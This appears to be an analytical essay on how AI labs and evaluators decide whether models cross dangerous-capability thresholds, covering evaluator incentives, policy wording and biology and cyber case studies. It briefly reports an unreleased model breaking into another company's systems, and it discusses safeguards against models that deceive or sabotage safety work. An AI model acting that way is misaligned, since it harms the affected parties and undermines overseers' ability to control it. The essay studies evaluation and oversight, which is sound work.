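Critics also examine evaluators' backgrounds and funding. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that also supports METR. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up supposedly independent evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

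Bak-Coleman complains that the public can't trust such evaluators to be independent, not that they raise too many alarms. The same network could push them toward too many alarms or too few, since a donor who worries about extinction may also own a large stake in an AI company. Bak-Coleman compares the arrangement to oil companies funding charities that in turn fund environmental watchdogs, where the usual fear is that the watchdogs will be too lenient.

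Leicht is more worried about the link between evaluation and lobbying. Many prominent evaluators share donors with policy groups that want governments to require evaluations, so those groups are in effect campaigning for the evaluators' funding. Leicht describes how Dan Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks it lost the bill a good deal of support.

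METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. It also commits to disclosing any conflicts of interest it can't remove. But it makes significant use of free tokens, the units companies use to meter the use of their models. If the companies withdrew these, METR would have to pay for them or do less research. Its rules therefore protect it better from companies' money than from their control of access, and they do little about the possibility that its other donors expect to hear of danger.

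Evaluators could also raise many alarms without any incentive to, because people who already expect danger are more likely to take the job. Suppose a test result is four times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. An evaluator who had put the chance of danger at 10% would now put it at 31%, while one who had put it at 40% would now put it at 73%. If both raise alarms only above 50%, only the second will raise one, even though both have the same evidence and face the same career penalties. Many METR staff had spent years around AI safety groups before joining, although few had held full-time technical jobs in the field. This doesn't show that their expectations are too high, since they may have joined because they understood the danger early.

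### Senator Moreno's letter

In an October 2026 letter, sent shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of taking an "alarmist approach" to AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Moreno asked how Amodei could invite Americans to invest their savings in a company that says its product might lead to their extinction. He cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go very badly and an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Moreno wanted Amodei to talk more about how AI can defend the country against the threats he describes.

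People who distrust AI warnings often suspect a commercial motive. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon*, for example, called it convenient that Amodei's fears would crush his competitors. Moreno instead thought that the warnings were hard to reconcile with the sale of shares, and he put public pressure on the person who had made them. The letter is therefore better evidence that alarms can harm those who raise them than that alarms benefit them. It is also only indirectly relevant to evaluation, because Amodei and the researcher were forecasting the future of AI, not reporting whether a model had crossed a threshold. An internal evaluator might still conclude that an alarm about a particular model would bring the company similar trouble.

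### What GPT-2 did to later warnings

Both sides can cite OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. OpenAI first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI had no written capability thresholds at the time, but its reasoning resembled that of a precautionary call, and it admitted that it wasn't sure the decision to withhold the full model was right.

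Some researchers mocked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, calling it a publicity stunt. People who doubt warnings about newer models still bring up GPT-2 as the harmless program that OpenAI considered too dangerous to release. In their view, OpenAI gained attention from its caution and made later warnings less believable. OpenAI released o1 despite evaluators' concerns, and Leicht similarly expects that if it does no serious damage, opponents of regulation will say that evaluators' opinions deserve little weight.

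Others think the gradual release of GPT-2 was a reasonable precaution that critics now misremember as a mistake. In March 2025, OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as unusually cautious for a model that seemed only modestly powerful. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later left the company, objected that a gradual release had made sense given what people knew in 2019. He also warned that OpenAI was starting to treat concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. If he is right, the memory of GPT-2 makes it riskier to raise an alarm today, because an evaluator who is merely uncertain may look foolish.

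The GPT-2 episode doesn't seem to have harmed the careers of those involved. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release in public. Both later helped found Anthropic. But OpenAI's leaders had chosen the staged release themselves, so neither man was defying his employer. An evaluator whose bosses want to launch a model is in a weaker position.

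### How each side can answer the other

Those who think false alarms hurt an evaluator's career more can accept most of what Leicht says about publicity. A frightening result does the company little harm, and may even advertise the model, unless it delays the launch. Leicht complains that companies publish worrying results and release their models regardless, and that evaluators rarely recommend for or against release. Evaluators might therefore exaggerate danger in public but still hesitate to recommend against a launch.

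Their opponents can point to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released less than four weeks after its precautionary call. If an alarm delays a release by only a few weeks and no individual is blamed, evaluators have little to fear from raising one. A company may also want its evaluators to be careful, since a disaster could bring lawsuits, regulation and a collapse in its share price. In this view, testing periods are short because of competition, and companies would want to know about dangers if they could find out quickly.

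Astra is a favorable case, though, because its hacking ability had clearly jumped and OpenAI's leadership accepted the alarm. Outsiders don't see the alarms that managers talked evaluators out of, or those that evaluators with weaker evidence never raised. The evidence for the opposite view has a similar gap, because journalists report on alarming results and resignations but not on evaluators who find nothing wrong and keep their jobs and funding.

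### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how often each kind of error is discovered and whether anyone then links it to a particular evaluator. People may also disagree about whether there was an error at all. Leicht notes that people who were already worried tend to see an alarming test result as confirmation, while skeptics say that the testers prompted the model to misbehave. An evaluator's reputation may therefore depend on which group is hiring.

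The two sides also differ on how companies treat an evaluator whose alarm delays a launch and proves correct. For outside groups, the corresponding questions are whether donors give more after alarming findings than after reassuring ones of the same quality, and whether companies cut back access after either.

Two more facts would help to separate the effects of incentives from those of beliefs. One is how much equity internal evaluators own and when they can sell it. The other is whether evaluators who came from AI safety circles judge the same test results differently from those who didn't. If they do, changing the penalties may not change many judgments.

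## The view that written thresholds matter more than personal penalties

A third view is that the company's written policy mostly determines whether an alarm is raised, whereas the first two views assume that evaluators have a real choice. The policy defines the dangerous capability and names the people who decide, and it may also set the burden of proof. Even a timid evaluator will often trigger extra safeguards if the company must show that a model is safe before skipping them, while even a bold evaluator will clear models on little evidence if someone must first show that the model is dangerous.

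### Three standards of proof

Suppose a policy counts a model as dangerous if it can carry out a certain attack in at least 1% of attempts. Testers run 50 attempts, and the model fails every time. A model exactly at the threshold would produce this result 61% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the model is below the threshold. With 95% confidence, it rules out only success rates above 5.8%.

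If the policy has the evaluator judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, the evaluator will say no, because nobody has seen it succeed. If the policy requires safeguards unless testers can rule out a crossing, the same 50 failures lead to an alarm. The phrase "may have crossed" is harder to apply, because it depends on how small a chance the company is willing to ignore. Suppose that before testing, experts saw a 20% chance that the model could succeed in 2% of attempts and an 80% chance that it couldn't do the attack at all. After the 50 failures, they would put the chance that it could do the attack at 8%. A company that acts at 5% would raise an alarm, and one that acts at 10% would not.

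The standard also affects how much testing a company will pay for. A company that wants to launch has a reason to fund the 299 attempts it takes to rule out a crossing if testers have to do that, but it is better off stopping at 50 if they have to prove a crossing. A short testing period therefore tends to produce precautionary calls under the first standard and misses under the second.

### What counts as dangerous

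The table paraphrases the main thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy and in OpenAI's framework of April 2025.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human help |
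| Cyber | None | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets |
| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI probably doubles the pace of progress | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

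Small differences in a threshold's wording can reverse an evaluator's judgment. A model that helps a novice create a pathogen but not release it might cross OpenAI's High threshold for biology but not Anthropic's, which also covers deployment. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, so an evaluator can't dismiss its help because last year's chatbots offered the same. Anthropic's second biological threshold, for new weapons, depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists. For that threshold, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

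The largest gap is in the cyber row. The table in Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so an evaluator there can neither miss one nor raise a false alarm about one. Anthropic can still test its models for hacking ability and restrict them, but it doesn't use the results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI would.

Anthropic and OpenAI both set numerical thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research, but they measure different things. If AI tools doubled a company's pace of progress for a year, that could meet Anthropic's threshold but would fall well short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speedup. If progress would have slowed by half without AI, and AI tools kept it at its old pace, Anthropic's threshold would not be crossed. Its policy has stated this since July, even though in both cases progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic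 reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may stay steady.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google defines each level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one of the main foreseeable routes to severe harm. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels, with proportionately lighter measures, for some of these areas.

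### Evidence, safety margins and the people who decide

OpenAI begins with automated tests and chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. If a model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold. The group can also decide that a model has crossed, or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or sessions with outside experts. It considers all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, so a high score alone doesn't determine its decision. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do and starts preparing safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

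Google uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning if a model could reach a critical level before its next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, assessors examine it more closely. If they decide that it is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. That is sensible if the original alert was too sensitive, but it also lets a company under pressure treat a warning as a reason to recalibrate. For AI research, Google can also use evidence of how much its own work has sped up, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into using models for AI research than it does.

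Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and a danger threshold. The current policy uses ninefold yearly growth in effective scale, which combines computing power with better algorithms, as an illustration. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would have given about ten months' warning, or about five if the pace of progress doubled. But Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer, because it couldn't make confident predictions of that kind with its methods. It replaced the number with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold.

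The people who make the final decision also run the business. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, and the officer is also responsible for interpreting the policy. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, can act without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse the decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls Google's new governance section thin and criticizes its reliance on internal judgment.

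### What the 2026 revisions changed

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if competitors don't. It reasons that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones could set the pace of development.

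Anthropic promises to delay under certain conditions. If it develops a model that crosses the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make the strong argument or loses its lead. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. An evaluator's alarm may therefore lead to a pause in one year and not in another, depending on what other companies are doing.

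The rewrite also shifted the burden of proof. Under the previous policy, clearing a model required showing that it was far enough from the threshold. The old threshold for AI research concerned the automation of entry-level research, which Anthropic was finding harder to rule out. The new one is much more demanding, and a model crosses it only if Anthropic determines that it has. Anthropic gave competition between companies, not this difficulty, as its reason for the rewrite, but the rewrite made a "not crossed" call easier to defend. Anthropic has kept a lower standard of proof for sabotage by AI systems, where the threshold is that serious sabotage is "plausible".

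Anthropic revised its AI research threshold again in April and July, and its threshold for new biological weapons in May. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, predicted that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments" but pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy.

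OpenAI changed its text less. In May it published a separate document on legal requirements and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a revision on August 18, but on September 1 the company judged GPT-6 Astra by its 2025 definition.

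### How the cost of safeguards affects the call

A company will be less willing to accept an alarm that commits it to something expensive. Suppose safeguards cost C whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevent a loss of L if it is. On average, the company gains from them if the probability of danger is above C/L. If L is 100, safeguards that cost 2 are worth having when that probability is above 2%, but safeguards that cost 30 are worth having only when it is above 30%. If an evaluator reports a 10% chance of danger, the safeguards are therefore worth their cost in the first case but not in the second, even though the model and the tests are the same.

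Finding that a model has crossed a threshold changes little if the safeguards are already running. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against biological misuse, so a new finding that a model could help people with basic training would have little effect. A finding that a model had reached OpenAI's Critical level would be far more disruptive, because the 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that such a model needs. A company can reduce this disruption by specifying these protections early, but OpenAI had not done so when it published the framework. Halting conditions aren't unusual, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted them in eight companies' policies.

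OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of the expense. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18 its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. These delays can't all be attributed to the threshold call, because another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the call did extend monitoring from Astra's training and evaluation to every internal use of the model with tools, and monitoring costs more as it covers more computing.

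Staged responses can make an early warning less disruptive. A company might restrict access and continue testing when a model may have crossed a threshold, then add the more burdensome protections once a crossing is likely. Google's tracked levels work somewhat like this. Google also doesn't require the deployment safeguards for misuse while a model is only being used internally or developed further, so an alarm about cyberattacks should disrupt fewer colleagues there than a Critical call at OpenAI. But Google may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches the level, in which case its evaluators can't know beforehand how disruptive an alarm will be.

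Personal penalties still matter under this view, because colleagues resent an alarm more when it triggers expensive safeguards. A policy with cheap first steps would reduce both the resentment and the company's costs.

### Limits on capability and limits on risk

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, and a risk threshold by how much harm is unacceptable at a given probability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, give the example of a limit on how far an AI system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because people ultimately care about harm, but also harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies first choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds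 to make decisions.

Suppose a company won't accept more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that its model leads to an attack that kills a thousand people. Its analysts think that two groups a year will attempt one, that the unprotected model would raise each group's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and that safeguards stop 99% of misuse. The added risk is 2 × 5% × 1%, or exactly 1 in 1,000. If ten groups try, the risk is five times the limit, and testing the model can't determine how many will try.

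With a capability threshold, the people who write the policy make such guesses in advance, and the evaluator only has to judge the model. A risk threshold requires the evaluator or a colleague to guess while a launch is waiting, so if career penalties influence judgment, they have more opportunities to do so. But a risk threshold also takes safeguards into account, so an alarm about a capable but well-protected model wouldn't look like a reason to cancel the model.

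Company policies now combine the two. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but this isn't a risk threshold because it doesn't include an acceptable probability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic now publishes reports every three to six months that estimate the risk remaining after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Google also considers the remaining risk, and may treat it as low if similarly capable models with few protections are already public.

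### The unpublished White House framework

The US government has its own evaluation framework, but few people can compare it with the companies' policies. President Trump ordered the framework on June 2, 2026, and the White House said on August 3 that it had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

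People briefed on the White House's AI framework told Axios that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition. The Next Web described classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day period for the government to examine a model before release. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably resemble evaluations already under way.

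Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller AI companies objected to the secrecy and that one critic called the arrangement a licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI should be overseen by a civilian agency whose work people can see and question.

Secret rules could protect government evaluators, because outsiders can't show that an official misapplied a threshold they have never read. Secrecy could also leave evaluators open to blame. If a model that the government cleared later causes harm, the official can't publicly cite the text to show that it required proof of danger. Nobody outside the process knows whether the framework requires officials to establish a danger or to rule one out, so it isn't yet evidence for or against the third view.

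### When the wording is vague

Critics of the third view can reply that these policies leave so much to judgment that the decision still falls to individuals, so their careers matter again. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as High in cybersecurity, supports this reply. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping the safeguards its framework required against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety work.

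OpenAI answered that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods. The framework mentions that ability in its description of the risk, but not in the neighboring list of safeguards, which requires protections against misalignment before High models are used internally at large scale. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought it was clear.

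Even under OpenAI's interpretation, someone had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for it and relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this ability. The framework doesn't specify who had the burden of proof, so OpenAI's staff in effect decided that too.

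OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of that group for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. Members who want another term therefore depend on the people whose launches they may delay, although there is no public evidence that any member has lost a seat over a judgment. Under the framework, the group should also recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

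A written threshold can be vague about the standard of proof as well as the capability. OpenAI used the phrase "cannot rule out" for its precautionary call on Astra, but its framework doesn't contain that phrase as a category for threshold calls. People at the company chose to act on that standard, though the same text would have allowed them to wait for more tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticizes the sections on safeguards for saying almost nothing about how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called flexibility the basic design principle of Anthropic's new policy and so paid less attention to its exact wording.

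California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with potentially millions of dollars in fines for violations. This may encourage companies to write less precise promises or change them before a launch, since either can reduce their legal risk. The law also makes an internal alarm more consequential, because an evaluator who writes that a model has crossed a threshold may create a new legal duty for the company.

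Still, some vague policies constrain people more than others. A threshold that requires a model to replace a whole research staff is hard to apply near the boundary, but it clearly excludes a model that only drafts code, and no penalty is likely to change that call. Penalties have more influence near the boundary. Suppose a policy makes the answer obvious whenever the chance of a crossing is below 5% or above 80%. The reluctant evaluator in the earlier invented example needed a 67% chance before raising an alarm, while society would have wanted one at 4.8%. Almost all of that gap falls within the range the policy leaves open.

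A more precise rule would narrow the gap. If the policy required an alarm at any probability above 20%, an evaluator who believed the chance was 30% would have to raise one. But an evaluator who feared the consequences could report 15%, and few people could prove the estimate wrong. Precise wording works best when the policy also specifies the evidence, such as the number of attempts, the tools the model must have and the score that triggers an alarm. Companies have been moving away from such details because tests go out of date quickly. Anthropic gave this reason in 2024 when it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance.

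Researchers could test the third view by giving the same evaluators the same results under different policies. If their calls changed with the wording and hardly varied from person to person, the text would matter more than the individuals. The natural experiments so far are poor substitutes for this test. Anthropic's threshold for AI research changed three times between February and July 2026, but its models also improved over those months, so a different call after a revision wouldn't show whether the new wording or the better models had caused it.

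## Disputed threshold decisions and what later evidence showed

Evaluators who fear false alarms more than misses should miss more dangerous capabilities than an impartial evaluator would, and those who fear misses more should raise more false alarms. Testing this requires judgments that later evidence can confirm or contradict. AI companies explain many of their judgments in system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models, and a handful of these judgments can now be checked by comparing the original tests with later evidence.

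### Two precautionary calls about biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy at the time required these protections unless the company had shown that a model was far enough below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach that threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background with such weapons. Anthropic said that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

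The most direct test was an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who don't. The system card says Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders at the consulting firm Deloitte gave average scores of 25% to the internet-only group, 42% to the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% to the group with Opus 4, though every participant made critical errors.

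| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a weapons plan | Up to 2.8 times the internet group's score is acceptable, and 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out a crossing, and above 80% indicates one | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
| Knowledge of biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 |
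| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Working designs that evade several screening methods | Working designs or evasion, but never both |
| Laboratory research questions | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three |

The planning result was on the acceptable side of the threshold, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it. That was reasonable for such a small trial, since the ratio would have been 2.86 if the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. Among the other results, one virology task suggested that the model had crossed the threshold, while the knowledge test, on which it did slightly worse than its predecessor, suggested that it had not.

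In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research group Epoch AI questioned whether Anthropic's tests supported the company's decision. The group pointed out that models had quickly neared perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk and clearly overtaken human experts. A test that every new model passes can't separate dangerous models from safe ones, and Anthropic had already set aside one virology test for this reason.

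In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo reported that the company's chief scientist said the newest models might help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic. That statement sounds more alarming than the company's formal claim. The decision to tighten safeguards inconvenienced legitimate users, because the new filters occasionally block harmless questions. Anthropic also accepted some extra computing costs and stricter internal security.

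In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, a level it defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of this ability.

ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on a test of virology troubleshooting. It beat them at correcting faulty laboratory protocols but stayed below the median expert's 42%. Its clearest gains came on ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature, chosen by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.

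OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together put a model over it. An evaluator who compares each model only with the one before it might never see an increase large enough to justify an alarm.

A technical problem could have led to a miss. During two of SecureBio's tests, ChatGPT agent apparently stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. Someone who saw only those two tests would have concluded that the new system was less capable than the old one.

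Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience, but it also made errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced attacker's work. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, defended turning on the safeguards without definitive evidence. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and having experts review some conversations, so part of the burden again fell on users.

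*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for making the decision without waiting for proof. This somewhat supports the view that alarms can improve a reputation, although the praise went to the company and not to any evaluator.

### Whether novices benefit in a laboratory

A written plan doesn't show whether a novice could do the physical work, and earlier laboratory studies, including one by Anthropic, had been small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger randomized trial, run between June and August 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Over eight weeks, 76 people worked with the internet alone and 77 also had AI models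 without safety filters. The models included Opus 4 and o3 but not ChatGPT agent.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. However, so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, with the low success rate among people without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

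Other measures in the trial favored AI slightly. People who had it grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The top of that range is below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable in its own trial, which suggests Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's number refers to a complete written plan, while the range refers to a single laboratory task. The laboratory trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and the novices had only four hours of training in using AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial, but the funders had no authority over its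 design.

Novices benefited much more from AI when they worked on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices who answered biology questions or completed biological programming tasks. The main result was that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, according to a comparison of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The models again included Opus 4 and o3. As one of the laboratory trial's researchers wrote for METR (2026), o3 had also outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. An evaluator with only these results would have had good reason to expect a large effect in the laboratory.

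The gap could mean that novices lack hands-on skill, which no written answer can supply. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organization RAND read the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on a task that required people to choose the right pieces of DNA and join them.

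In the original analysis, hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle because 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials asked for the correct ones, but only 12 built the required DNA. However, many of the 56 had also requested several wrong pieces. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

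Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models in the 2025 trial had often given bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. But the reanalysis doesn't strengthen the case that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, since a model that recommends the wrong DNA isn't giving a novice the help that the threshold describes. The 2025 models did worse with poor prompts, though, so a novice who was better at prompting might have got more from them.

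The laboratory trial also suggests that Anthropic was right to clear Claude Sonnet 4, whose group had scored 1.70 times as high as the internet group in the planning trial. Novices in the laboratory could use Sonnet 4 together with several stronger models and still gained no significant advantage. This result is weak evidence for the clearance, just as it is weak evidence against an alarm about Opus 4.

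This evidence does not make Anthropic's statement about Opus 4 wrong, because the laboratory trial began only after the model's release. In a later account, Anthropic still described the decision as precautionary. Repeating the trial with newer models would provide more evidence about current dangers, but it would not change the assessment of the 2025 decisions. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reported that forecasters would associate a fivefold advantage in such a repeat with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

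### A staff survey as evidence

Anthropic's threshold for AI research used to be the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. No benchmark measures this directly, so in 2025 Anthropic combined its tests of Opus 4 with a survey of its own researchers, who all agreed that the model fell short.

In that case, an evaluator could have reached the same conclusion without the survey, because most of the tests supported it. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 hard programming problems, while even a lower checkpoint required more than half. It also did worse than its predecessor on one of two sets of research tasks.

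Employee surveys become more influential as models pass more of the tests. Employees who have used a model in their work for weeks may notice weaknesses that no benchmark reveals. But they work for the company whose launch depends on the answer, and some may own its shares. They also talk to one another, so matching answers are not independent evidence. Their answers may depend on whether they imagine the model as it is or with better tools. Outsiders can't reproduce those employees' impressions years later the way they can rerun a benchmark.

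Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 despite the growing doubts described earlier. The model's *System Card* (2026) links to a sabotage risk report that Anthropic published on February 10. Anthropic had already committed to such reports for frontier models more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so the main visible consequence of the doubts was a report it had already promised.

Anthropic replaced the threshold with a more demanding one later that month. If someone now showed that Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job, that would prove the February decision was a miss, but no current safeguard depends on whether it could.

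### GPT-5.3-Codex and its two sets of critics

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the threshold for models that can automate either attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of valuable software flaws. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed this threshold but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed the warning level on all three of the company's main tests.

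The first test, a set of professional hacking puzzles, showed no real improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex. The score rose from 87% to 90% on the second, which measures how consistently a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications. OpenAI had earlier cleared GPT-5.2-Codex because it lacked the necessary consistency. If both models took the same 34 challenges three times each, the increase is about three more successful attempts.

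The third test, in which a model must carry out complete attacks on simulated networks, gave stronger evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, and its predecessor passed eight. However, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts, so a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time. The simulated networks also lacked the active defenses of a hardened target, and OpenAI acknowledged that a model could pass all three tests without having High capability.

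Irregular, an outside security company, got less alarming results. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of realistic, multistage attacks. On the company's three other sets of challenges, it did no better overall than GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had already cleared. However, Irregular ran the two models with different software. A skeptic could use these results to argue that the alarm was premature.

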